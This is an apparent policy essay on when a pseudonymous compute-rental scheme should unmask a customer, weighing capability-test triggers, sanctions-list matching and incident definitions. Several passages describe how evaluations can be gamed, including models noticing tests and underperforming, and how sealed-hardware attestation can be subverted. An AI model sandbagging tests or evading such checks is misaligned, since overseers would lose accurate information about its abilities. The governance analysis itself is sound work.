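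Each provider could use a different code for the same customer so that the regulator couldn't follow the customer's whole history. The body that issues the codes can match them, so it would add up the customer's usage across providers and alert the regulator only when the total reached the threshold. The regulator would learn less about harmless customers, but it couldn't check the totals or spot a customer who repeatedly stopped just below the threshold.

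The codes have to stay the same throughout a training run, whoever adds up the jobs. If the issuing body replaced them every January, a run that started in October and continued into February would look like two runs. Seferis and Fist's method is meant to catch runs of up to three years, so the job records and the sealed identity file would have to be kept for at least that long. Otherwise the escrow holder might destroy the file after the first job and have no name to release when a later job took the total over the threshold.

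## Should a dangerous-capability finding reveal the customer?

A regulator with a perfect count of operations would still not know whether customer 4417's model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Under a capability trigger, the escrow holder would release the customer's name if testing showed that it could. This trigger would not expose customers who train large but harmless models, and in principle it could catch dangerous models from small runs.

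The trigger would be a dangerous-capability finding, which is a signed statement from a named tester that a particular model has reached a defined level of a dangerous ability. As with any signed finding, the hard part is the judgment the tester must make before signing.

### Four choices behind a score

The tester's choice of test can determine the result. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark. The other results in the table come from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a company that tests models for developers. Suppose the trigger fires at 85 percent.

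| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Result | Fires at 85%? |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | Yes |
| Short, well-defined hacking tasks | 20 of 22 solved at least once (91%) | Yes |
| Complete attacks, from planning to recovery | 59% on average | No |
| Real software and hardware, easy tasks | 63% | No |
| Real software and hardware, hard tasks | 39% | No |
| Real software and hardware, elite tasks | None solved | No |

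All six rows measure hacking ability. Even the difficulty labels are unreliable, since the model solved a smaller share of the medium tasks (30 percent) than of the hard ones.

The tester also has to decide how many tokens and how many attempts to give the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, allows up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A tester who stopped at 10 million could miss abilities that appear only with more tokens. Too few attempts could also miss an ability, since a model that succeeds one time in ten has a 27 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 65 percent chance in ten.

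Test results also depend on the tools and techniques the model can use. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. The admission is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026).

Finally, someone has to choose which score counts. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Its score is therefore 30 percent if the rule counts completed attacks, 69 percent if it counts average steps, or "solved" if one success is enough. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, so the tester must also specify which version the finding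 covers.

Drafters could specify all of this in advance. For example, the trigger might fire if a model with its safeguards off completes the 32-step attack in at least five of ten attempts, with 100 million tokens per attempt. This rule is precise enough to apply automatically, and it would have fired for the newer version of Mythos Preview but not the older one. But AISI reported the first complete attack in April 2026, and by December two models had beaten its hardest network, so a test written into law that spring would have been too easy by the end of the year.

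### How developers define their levels

The leading developers already have frameworks that set out which abilities they consider dangerous. A law could borrow those definitions.

| Developer | Example of a level | What a checker would have to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | "Significantly", "basic" and "catastrophic" |
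| OpenAI, "High" | The model can develop working attacks on well-defended systems through unknown flaws, or assist complex intrusions with real-world effects | "Well-defended" and "assist" |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal | "Many", "hardened" and "new" |
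| Google DeepMind | The model gives enough help with major cyberattacks to add to the expected harm on a severe scale | "Enough" and "expected harm" |

Anthropic's wording comes from the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The OpenAI entry draws on Claims Journal's *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose ‘High’ Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The Google DeepMind entry paraphrases the September 2025 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

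Companies define these levels differently. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no separate row for cyberattacks, so a law that used each company's own levels would treat the same hacking ability differently depending on who trained the model. The levels also describe effects in the world, and somebody has to judge whether a test score is good evidence of them. Google DeepMind's framework handles this with early-warning tests, whose alert thresholds signal that a model may be approaching a level, and an unmasking scheme would treat that signal as a flag.

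Anthropic has tried fixed triggers and moved away from them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy, from 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. In October 2024 the company dropped tests specified in advance, saying that they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed often. It also changed one threshold, for a model's ability to copy itself and operate without human help, into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would now lead to further evaluation instead of automatically bringing in stricter safeguards. In the July 2026 version, the company acknowledges that it can't yet give much detail in advance about which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

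Anthropic's experience is discouraging for anyone who wants an automatic trigger, because the company has full access to its own models and years of practice at testing them. But it also has an interest in keeping its options open, so its experience doesn't prove that fixed tests are impossible.

Two recent statements, made a day apart, differed on whether Anthropic's threshold for AI speeding up AI research had been met. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects the pace of progress to double, plausibly because of automation. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that a document published with Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9 concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. The next day, Anthropic told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out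 that both can be true, since one statement is about a model and the other is about the company's direction. An unmasking rule would have to specify which kind of statement counts. It should count only statements about existing models, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

Anthropic also revised the definition of this threshold in April and July 2026. If the law referred to a developer's own policy, the developer could change the trigger by editing that policy.

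### Safeguards as a precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter security measures and restrictions meant mainly to prevent misuse for weapons of mass destruction. It had not established that the model required them. But under an earlier edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release a model with the ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, and it could no longer show that with confidence.

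OpenAI did something similar in August 2026. After internal tests of Astra, then unreleased, it concluded that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work that didn't meet its new security requirements and announced the decision the next day, before it had finished testing.

Both companies found that they couldn't be sure a model was safe, but neither found that it was dangerous. Their findings would have set off a trigger for "cannot rule out" but not one that required proof. Suppose a tester examines 50 customers' models, clears 40, confirms that 2 are dangerous and remains unsure about 8. A trigger that requires proof reveals 2 customers and may miss dangerous models among the 8. A "cannot rule out" trigger reveals 10 customers, up to 8 of them wrongly.

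The uncertain group could well grow. In February 2026 Anthropic said that confidently ruling out an AI research threshold was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". The looser trigger would also penalize honesty. A developer loses fairly little by admitting doubt when the result is extra security, but if admitting doubt reveals its name, it has a reason to declare the model safe.

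### A test with a setup error

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) is about as close as anyone has come to a clear finding. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI says the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

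GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts to hack the network, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists reservations about this result: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Switching off the safeguards matters if the question is what the public can do with the released model. It is the right choice for unmasking, because a front that trains its own model can remove the safeguards. The US government's testing center also tests models this way. NIST (2026), its parent agency, reports that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

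The other two reservations are harder to dismiss. A lawyer for a pseudonymous customer could argue that a network without defenders isn't "hardened", and that a model with a head start didn't break in by itself. AISI weighed these points and still reached a sensible conclusion, but an automatic trigger would leave no room for that kind of judgment.

A strict procedure could deal with the setup error by not counting any result where the tester departed from the published method until the tester has repeated the test correctly. AISI put the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168, so 12 new runs would cost about $2,000 plus staff time. A regulator can afford to require that, though rebuilding the network could take longer than the runs.

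### Scoring 81 percent instead of 90.5

Developers can also change a test result by changing the model. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, left cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The model's predecessor scored 33 percent.

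A trigger set at 85 percent would have fired on the more capable version but not on the one that Moonshot released. A regulator might be pleased if the threshold led a pseudonymous customer to choose a less capable version too. That would make the customer less dangerous, as the threshold was meant to do, whereas renting 9,999 chips to stay under a chip threshold would not.

But an improvement of 9.5 points may matter little. The released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, and someone with the weights can put back what the developer left out. Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot published the weights on November 4.

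To check whether the developer really reduced the model's dangerous capability, a tester could fine-tune a copy on cyberattack material, using a fixed and fairly small amount of compute, and test it again. If the score stayed at 81 percent, the developer would have removed a capability that is hard to restore. If it rose above 85 percent, the developer would have lowered the score without doing much about the danger, and the trigger should fire.

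Whoever writes the rule also has to decide whether it covers every version of a model or only the final one. If Moonshot trained a complete version that scored 90.5 percent, that version existed on somebody's chips and a thief could have taken it. Covering every version would include this one, but it would also discourage developers from making this kind of comparison, which is useful to everyone else.

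A fixed score could also reveal customers who fine-tune open models for ordinary purposes. If the threshold had been 80 percent, anyone who downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro and fine-tuned it for bookkeeping would have had a model above it. In 2025, AISI found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in its tests. It has since measured smaller gaps, though it cautions that open models may not match the most recent jumps. A trigger that reveals only a few leading developers today could therefore reveal ordinary businesses within about a year. Exempting abilities that a model had before the customer trained it would prevent this, but the tester would then also need to test the original model.

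### Who can test a customer without a name?

The developer is the easiest tester to arrange. Customer 4417 knows its own model and could send the regulator a result under its code instead of its name. But it would then be deciding whether to expose itself, and the regulator, not knowing who it was, couldn't use its reputation to judge the result. The 2024 US proposal left a similar gap by not specifying who would determine a model's capabilities.

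An outside evaluator is more credible, and the contract could follow Anthropic's policy for reviewers of its risk reports. A reviewer must have no financial interest in the company and must keep confidential information secret, but is otherwise free to publish criticism. Anthropic picks the reviewers, with the approval of a trust that oversees the company. For a pseudonymous customer, the contract would also require the evaluator to keep the customer's name secret, and the body that issues the codes should choose the evaluator so that the customer can't pick a lenient one.

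The evaluator might not need the customer's name, since the provider could host the model and relay the questions and answers. The evaluator may still be able to identify the customer, because the model may give its maker's name when asked, and an expert may recognize its style. Exact scores can also identify the customer if it later publishes the same numbers, so the evaluator should tell the regulator only whether the model reached the capability threshold.

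More intrusive testing makes the customer's identity harder to keep secret. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes legislation with required testing, audits and embedded evaluators, who have access much like an employee's. An evaluator working inside a company would know which company it is, so the pseudonym would depend on that person's silence.

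Governments could do the testing themselves, but the US arrangement would be a poor basis for a trigger. The framework for vetting new models before release is voluntary, and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the administration has no plans to publish it. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, describes a classified threshold, so customers would have no advance warning. Some secrecy is justified because developers could train a model on published questions. A regulator could keep only the tasks secret and publish the ability it tests for, the number of attempts, the budget and the pass mark.

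### What sealed hardware can prove

A machine could also run the test without showing anyone the model. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains the trusted execution environments behind confidential computing, which are sealed areas of a chip. A capability test might use one as follows:

1. The evaluator and the customer agree on a test program, and both inspect it.
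2. The machine loads the program, and the chip records a fingerprint of the software.
3. The chip signs that fingerprint with a key that its manufacturer has certified. This signed record is called an attestation.
4. Both sides check the attestation. The customer then releases the key to its encrypted weights, and the evaluator releases the key to the secret tasks.
5. The program runs the test and sends out the customer's code, a fingerprint of the weights and the word "reached" or "not reached".

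If the hardware is sound, attestation proves that a particular program started on a genuine chip. If the program is carefully written, attestation can also show which weights it tested without revealing them. Parts of the technology are already in commercial use. Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode with its own attestation, and Apple, Google and WhatsApp use similar designs for private AI services.

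A weak test still produces a perfectly valid attestation. Gloria Z also describes several ways in which the attestation itself can mislead:

- The fingerprint may not cover every setting that affects the result. A hidden option that cuts the model's reasoning short could turn "reached" into "not reached".
- Someone with physical access can tap the connection between the chip and its memory, and other software on the same machine can sometimes infer secrets from the chip's timing or power use.
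- Anyone who controls the manufacturer's keys can, in principle, produce attestations for a test that never took place.
- The operator can run a second, unmonitored program beside the attested one. In a data center of 10,000 chips, 1 percent of the capacity would be enough for about 10²⁴ operations in 100 days.

Gloria Z addresses international treaties, where the party under inspection may own the building and have influence over the chip's manufacturer. A rental scheme is somewhat easier to secure because Customer 4417 never touches the chips and would need the provider's help to attack them physically.

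A bigger worry is that Customer 4417 could submit a different model, such as a half-trained version, and the attestation would be accurate about the wrong model. To prevent this, attested software would have to supervise the training and fingerprint each version as it appeared. Researchers have tried related methods on small models, but Gloria Z notes that they still need testing with frontier models, which are too large for a single sealed area. A 100-million-token attack on a simulated network would also have to fit inside the sealed system. For now, sealed hardware seems better suited to protecting an outside evaluator's work than to replacing the evaluator.

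### Paying developers not to look

All these arrangements assume that somebody wants to run the test. If a finding releases the customer's name, the customer may prefer not to know. Let V be what testing is worth to the developer after its costs, h the developer's own estimate of the chance of a finding, and U, as before, its loss from being identified. It will test voluntarily if:

V > hU

Suppose testing is worth $1 million to a developer and being identified would cost it $5 million. It will test only if it thinks the chance of a finding is below 20 percent. Developers with harmless models would keep testing, but those with the most reason for concern would stop. Famous companies lose little by being identified, so they would also keep testing, and the trigger would mostly reveal them.

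Testing less can be as effective as not testing at all for avoiding a dangerous-capability finding. A developer can allow the model fewer attempts, a smaller budget or fewer tools, and outsiders may never notice. In 2024, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that its tests had left out some techniques, when doing so carried little penalty. A developer that risked having its identity revealed might not disclose such gaps.

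The customer can also delay the finding. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The 30 days start only when it makes that determination, so a less careful company could adopt the same rule and put off deciding. If customer 4417 delays its test until after day 100, it can copy the weights elsewhere before anyone signs a finding.

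### Unmasking when no test arrives

A regulator could remove the incentive to avoid testing by requiring an approved test of every model above a compute threshold and revealing the identity of any customer that doesn't file the results. A checker wouldn't have to judge whether the model is dangerous, only confirm that the filing had the right code, an approved evaluator's signature, a fingerprint of the weights and the required number of attempts.

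Skipping the test now costs the developer U for certain. If a finding also unmasks, the developer tests when V − hU > −U, or:

V > −(1 − h)U

Suppose the test costs $1 million and has no other benefit, so V is −$1 million, and U is still $5 million. The developer will test if it thinks the chance of a finding is below 80 percent. Above 80 percent, it won't test, but the regulator will get its name anyway.

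The rule works better if it reveals the developer's identity only when a test is missing, and a dangerous-capability finding just raises a flag. The developer then has much less to gain from running a weak test, because a finding no longer automatically reveals its name. It may still worry about what the flag will lead to.

A trigger based on missed deadlines can expose harmless customers. Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late in 2024, partly because it was improving them, and a strict trigger would have revealed its identity. Evaluators may also have too little capacity. If 80 customers need tests and evaluators can finish only 60 in time, the rule would wrongly reveal 20 customers. The customer's deadline should therefore apply to handing over the model, and the evaluator should have a separate deadline. A warning sent through the provider and a fixed grace period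 would keep most honest mistakes from revealing a customer's identity.

The timing also depends on how complete the model is. Customer 4417 passes 10²⁵ operations on day 29, but its model has had less than a third of its training by then and may fail tests that it would later pass. The rule would therefore need one test soon after the threshold, to give the regulator time to act, and another at the end of the run, to give a more accurate result.

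A trigger that reveals customers when a required test is missing is better at catching those who ignore the rule than those who cheat. A front company could submit a different model for testing, or train its model to do badly on the test. Models may also underperform when they recognize a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that Anthropic's models may notice testing more often than the company believes.

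The compute threshold also reopens a gap that capability testing was supposed to close. A customer could fine-tune an open model for cyberattacks with too little compute to be required to file a test.

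## Should a sanctions-list match reveal the customer?

A sanctions list names people and companies, so checking a customer against one doesn't require testing the customer's model or guessing the customer's plans. But a regulator that receives pseudonymous reports can't do this check, because the reports identify customers only by code.

Two public US government lists matter most. The Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals covers people and companies that US businesses may not deal with. Exporters need a license to send certain American technology to foreign parties on the Commerce Department's Entity List.

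### Checking a sealed name

The escrow holder can download the sanctions lists, compare them on its own computers with the customer names in its sealed files, and release nothing unless it finds a match. For customers who don't match, the regulator would receive only a signed record of which version of each list the escrow holder used, and when. An auditor could test the system by planting invented customers with listed names.

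A government may also want to check customers against a list it can't publish, such as a list of people under investigation. Li, Ranbaduge and Ng (2024), in *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence*, warn that a bank given such a list might tip off a suspect, or close the account before investigators have their evidence. Private set intersection avoids this by letting two parties find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. *Private Information Retrieval and Its Applications* (2023) gives the example of an airline and a security agency looking for suspected terrorists among the passengers.

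Li and colleagues describe a simple version. Suppose an authority's secret list contains parties with identity numbers 3 and 8, and the escrow holder has files on customers 5 and 8.

1. The authority writes a formula that equals zero only for numbers on its list: f(x) = (x − 3)(x − 8) = x² − 11x + 24.
2. It encrypts the numbers 1, −11 and 24 and sends them to the escrow holder. The encryption is homomorphic, which means that the escrow holder can calculate with the numbers without being able to read them.
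3. For each customer number d, the escrow holder picks a random number r, calculates r × f(d) + d in encrypted form, and returns the result.
4. The authority decrypts the results. For customer 8, f(8) is zero, so the result is 8, which is on its list. For customer 5, f(5) is −6. If r is 7, the result is −37, which is not on the list.

A real system uses remainders after division by a very large number, so the second result looks random and the authority can't work back to customer 5. The escrow holder learns the list's length but not who is on it.

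The method assumes that every party has a unique identity number. If the two sides used names instead, "Acme Ltd" and "Acme Limited" would not match. The authority also learns of a match as soon as it decrypts the result, which leaves no time for a checker to catch a mistake in the records.

A dishonest authority could do much more damage. Li and colleagues note that repeated queries can reveal an organization's entire dataset. If only 12 developers could plausibly be behind the codes, an authority could put all 12 on its list and learn in one query which of them have sealed files. An independent party would have to approve the list and limit the number of queries. An automatic trigger should therefore use only published lists, which the escrow holder can check without this method. Investigators with a secret list could still make case-by-case requests.

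### From a similar name to a confirmed match

A list check can produce three findings, and only two of them are good grounds for releasing a name.

| Finding | What the escrow holder knows | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Similar name | The customer's name resembles one on the list | Check further before telling anyone |
| Confirmed match | The name and at least one other identifier agree, and none conflicts | Release the name |
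| Ownership by a listed party | The customer is not on the list, but listed parties own half of it or more | Release the name if the ownership records are verified |

The other identifier might be a company registration number, an address or an owner's date of birth. The escrow holder should not report similar names to the regulator, because knowing that customer 4417's name resembles a listed one would help the regulator guess who the customer is.

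The case of Sergio Ramirez shows what can happen when a company skips the second check. In February 2011 he tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in California. The dealer ordered a credit report from TransUnion, one of the three largest US credit-reporting agencies. The first page carried an alert that his name matched the Treasury's list. The salesman refused to sell him the car, saying he was on "a terrorist list", so his wife bought it.

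According to the Ninth Circuit appeals court's opinion in *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), TransUnion's supplier compared only first and last names with the sanctions list. Ramirez's credit report contained enough information to clear him, since he was born in 1976 and the two listed men were born in 1951 and the 1960s. TransUnion used at least one additional identifier for every other kind of data it collected. After losing an earlier lawsuit, it started requiring an exact match of both names, which reduced the false-positive rate from about 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. It still couldn't confirm that any of the alerts it had sold were correct.

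Between January and July 2011, TransUnion told 8,185 people who had asked for their credit reports that they were potential matches for names on a sanctions list. That figure understates the problem because, as Mullenix (2021) explains in *The Ghost of Spokeo*, it leaves out people who lost credit because of an alert but never asked for their file. A jury awarded the 8,185 people more than $60 million, which the Ninth Circuit reduced to about $40 million.

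Howe's *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit* reports that in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that most of the 8,185 people with false alerts in their TransUnion files had no right to sue. The court held that 1,853 of them had suffered a concrete harm because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 had not, because their alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files. The four dissenters would have let them sue too because Congress had given them that right.

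The court was deciding who could sue, so the ruling doesn't endorse matching by name alone. But it distinguishes between keeping a false match and passing it on, and that distinction is useful for an escrow holder. If the escrow holder wrongly matches a customer and then clears it, the customer loses very little. The customer would probably struggle to sue in federal court, so an auditor would have to look for such errors. A customer whose name reaches the authority by mistake might have a better case, although TransUnion sent its alerts to businesses, not to a government office.

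### How often names mislead

If TransUnion's 0.5 percent was a share of everyone it screened, the same software would wrongly match about five of every 1,000 harmless compute customers. True matches could easily be rarer. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British banks and other financial firms, reported in *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) that 95 percent of the firms that screened their customers had found no true match since 2022. Some firms may have missed matches, but most alerts must still be false.

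Checking a second identifier, such as date of birth, greatly reduces false matches. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested 12,200 invented customers against the British and EU lists. A search by name alone flagged 135.5 harmless customers per 1,000, and checking dates of birth reduced this to 24.4. Huyut deliberately included many people with the same or similar names as listed people, so a real bank should see far fewer false alarms, and the reduction is more informative than either figure.

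The name search also missed 31 percent of the listed people whose Arabic names Huyut respelled in Turkish, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. A looser search would find more of them but also produce more false alarms.

Most compute customers are companies, and their names cause similar problems. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) tested matching methods on names such as "Havin Bank Limited", which is the same company as "Havin Bank Ltd" but not "Haven Banking Co." Standard matching software gave the right and wrong pairs similar scores on average. Large language models produced 92 percent fewer false positives and found 11 percent more of the real matches.

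Language models could help an escrow holder sort similar names, but they shouldn't make the final decision. The three models Huyut tested wrongly cleared 1.5 to 2.2 percent of the listed people the name search had found. A fixed rule can at least be checked by applying it again.

Even an exact name match is sometimes not enough to identify someone. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of banned persons. They have different fathers and different national identity numbers, but a rule-based matching program scored them at 0.98 out of 1 as the same man. The median record in the paper's dataset has only five fields filled in, so the escrow holder may have nothing but a name to compare. It should then ask the customer for more documents, through the provider, as part of a routine identity check. If the list gives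 no second identifier, the escrow holder can't confirm the match and should keep the file sealed.

### Companies that listed parties own

A listed laboratory can rent chips through a subsidiary with a different name. To prevent this, the Treasury treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned parties own at least half of it. The Commerce Department adopted a similar test, the Affiliates Rule, in September 2025. It extends the Entity List's restrictions to any company in which listed parties together own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly (Federal Register, 2025). A company covered this way then counts as a restricted owner itself.

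Suppose customer 4417 belongs partly to a holding company, and a listed laboratory owns a share of the holding company.

| Ownership | Laboratory's share, multiplied through | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory owns 60% of the holding company, which owns 50% of the customer | 30% | Yes |
| Laboratory owns 49% of the holding company, which owns all of the customer | 49% | No |

In the first row, the laboratory's 60 percent stake makes the holding company restricted, and the holding company's 50 percent stake makes the customer restricted. In the second row, the holding company falls just short of the threshold, so the rule doesn't reach the customer, even though the laboratory indirectly owns a larger share of the customer than in the first row. The test is arbitrary near the threshold, but anyone with the ownership records can apply it and get the same answer.

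The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it from November 10, 2025 to November 9, 2026. BIS estimated that this would save exporters from filing 245 license applications. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027. As of December 2026, a wholly owned subsidiary of a company on the Entity List therefore doesn't automatically face its parent's restrictions.

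An unmasking trigger that simply referred to the Affiliates Rule would have switched on in September 2025 and off in November, and might switch on again in January 2027, even if customer 4417's owners stayed the same. The unmasking law should therefore contain its own ownership test.

### Where the parent company is based

The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so it covers a different set of customers than a sanctions list does.

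| Customer | List match, including 50 percent ownership | Headquarters test |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of a listed Chinese laboratory | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese game studio on no list | No | Yes |
| Listed company based in a country without a US arms embargo | Yes | No |
| Singapore joint venture, half owned by a listed Chinese laboratory and half by a local investor | Yes | Depends on who counts as the ultimate parent |

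The headquarters test is harder to avoid by creating a new subsidiary, because the subsidiary still has the same parent. It also catches a dangerous Chinese company that no official has put on a list. But it would reveal the game studio and every other harmless Chinese customer. If 100 reported customers had Chinese parents and five of them were on a list, the headquarters test would reveal 95 customers that the list would not. A licensing rule can cover such a broad group because a license officer can approve the harmless customers, but an automatic trigger operates without that review.

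BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires data centers to investigate any "direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the covered countries. Control can come from a loan, a contract or a family tie as well as from shares. Somebody has to judge whether it exists, so in a pseudonymous scheme, suspected control should only raise a flag, without revealing the customer.

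### Shell companies and missing owners

A front can avoid a name match by registering a new company, which no list will include and which costs very little compared with losing its chips. The ownership test is meant to catch this, but it depends entirely on records of who owns the company.

Those records are often poor. The FCA reports that some British firms struggled to trace owners through several layers of companies, or to interpret complicated forms of control. In suspected breaches, customers used relatives, close associates and other intermediaries to hide their links to sanctioned people. A listed party can also use a nominee to hold shares on its behalf, in which case the escrow holder's file would be complete but name the wrong owner.

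The 25 percent cutoff in the 2024 US proposal would allow even accurate records to leave out small owners. Suppose five listed parties each own 10 percent of customer 4417. Together they own half, which should meet the ownership test, but none of them has to appear in the file. To add up small stakes, the scheme would need to record every listed party's share, however small, at each layer of ownership.

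A list check will also clear the wrong company if the sealed file names only a reseller, so each of the reseller's large customers would need its own file and code.

Penalties for false ownership statements would make nominees riskier to use. The issuing body could also compare the declared owners with company registers and with whoever pays the bills. A mismatch would only be a flag, since a parent company or investor may pay for ordinary reasons. These measures probably wouldn't stop a government-backed front with time to prepare. A list match would mostly reveal careless listed parties, customers who are listed after their run begins, and subsidiaries whose owners are on record. Its advantage is that it should expose very few harmless customers if a second identifier must also match.

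### Listings that change during a run

A customer who passes the check can be added to a list later, so the escrow holder has to repeat the check whenever a list or a customer's ownership changes. The FCA describes a bank that screened a payment when it went out but not when it came back. Britain had sanctioned the original sender in the meantime, and the bank returned money to the sender that it should have frozen.

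Speed matters because a new listing is public, so the customer can see it and react. The FCA found that some customers moved money out of their accounts shortly after somebody was sanctioned, and customer 4417 could copy out its weights just as quickly. In 2025, British firms took an average of 116 days to report a potential breach after identifying it, which is longer than a 100-day training run. The escrow holder should check every list daily and have a day or two to confirm a match.

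According to Morrison Foerster, the remote-access rule can also apply to a data center that starts serving restricted companies after the chips have arrived. An unmasking trigger should likewise apply if a listed company buys customer 4417 halfway through its run.

The right response is less clear if the customer is listed after the run has ended. The customer may have done nothing illegal, but a listed party now has a large model. The government knows whom it has just listed, so it can make a case-by-case request instead of relying on automatic release. Automatic release is more useful while the customer is still renting chips, because their access can still be cut off.

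Delisting a customer can't undo the release of its name. If the government delists customer 4417 on day 60, three weeks after the authority learned its name, the rule can at most require the authority to delete the file. BIS estimates that preparing a request for removal or modification takes 15 hours, though the decision can take much longer. The escrow holder should check the list again just before releasing a name, so that a company delisted that morning stays pseudonymous.

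### Whose list, and whose politics?

Governments disagree about whom to sanction. Huyut found 5,296 different people behind 7,103 entries on the British and EU lists, so at most about a third of them appeared on both. Spelling differences may have hidden more overlaps. Britain and the EU are allies, and lists from rival governments have much less in common. China, for example, restricts several American defense companies.

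If any country's list could set off the trigger, any government could expose a foreign customer by listing it. The rule should name particular lists, such as those with legal force where the provider operates. A provider with data centers in several countries may then have to apply several lists. The designated authority in each country should receive only the names that match that country's list.

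Critics can also object that even a single country's list is political. US law lets BIS list foreign parties it considers a threat to national security and foreign policy, and US foreign policy changes over time. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the latest suspension of the Affiliates Rule to trade negotiations between the US and China. A match therefore proves that officials listed the party, not that its training run is dangerous.

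This is a good reason not to treat a match as evidence of guilt, but a weaker reason to reject the trigger, because listing a company has consequences well beyond the compute scheme. Officials who wanted to expose customer 4417 would first have to guess who it was, then publicly restrict that company's trade. If they guessed wrong, they would start a dispute with an unrelated company and learn nothing about customer 4417. The small number of frontier developers makes guessing easier, but publicly listing a company still has far more serious consequences than an official's private request to open a file.

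### Does a match need a compute condition?

A match on the Treasury's sanctions list should reveal the customer regardless of the size of the training run. Mullenix notes that US companies face civil and criminal penalties for dealing with a listed party, so a US provider may not rent such a customer even one chip. Waiting for the run to pass 10²⁶ operations would let an illegal rental of 10,000 H100s continue for 289 days.

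US providers already have to avoid dealing with listed parties, and should turn away a listed customer before it gets a code. The trigger is useful when the provider has overlooked a listed owner, or when the listing comes after the customer gets its code.

The Entity List is less simple because it restricts the supply of particular technology instead of banning all business. Renting cloud computing has traditionally not counted as an export, so renting to a listed company could be legal. But officials have already named the company as a concern, and acting only on confirmed matches should expose few other customers. Adding a second compute threshold would protect hardly any harmless customers, and listed companies could avoid being identified by staying below it.

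Providers would report only runs above about 10²⁴ operations. Without that threshold, the scheme would require a sealed identity file on everyone who rents a single chip, to catch the few listed parties among them. Only the headquarters test would need a higher threshold, since most of the companies it covers are harmless and the November rule allows data centers to serve them up to a certain capacity.

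## Should an incident reveal the customer?

Laws in California, New York and the EU require some AI developers to report serious incidents to a government office. An unmasking rule could borrow those laws' definitions and reveal a customer's name once its model has caused such an incident. Nobody would then have to predict harm from a test score. But an incident usually involves a model already in use, while the code that stands in for the customer's name is attached to a training run, so someone would have to trace the model back to the run that produced it.

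### What counts as an incident

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" as any of these events:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.
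- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
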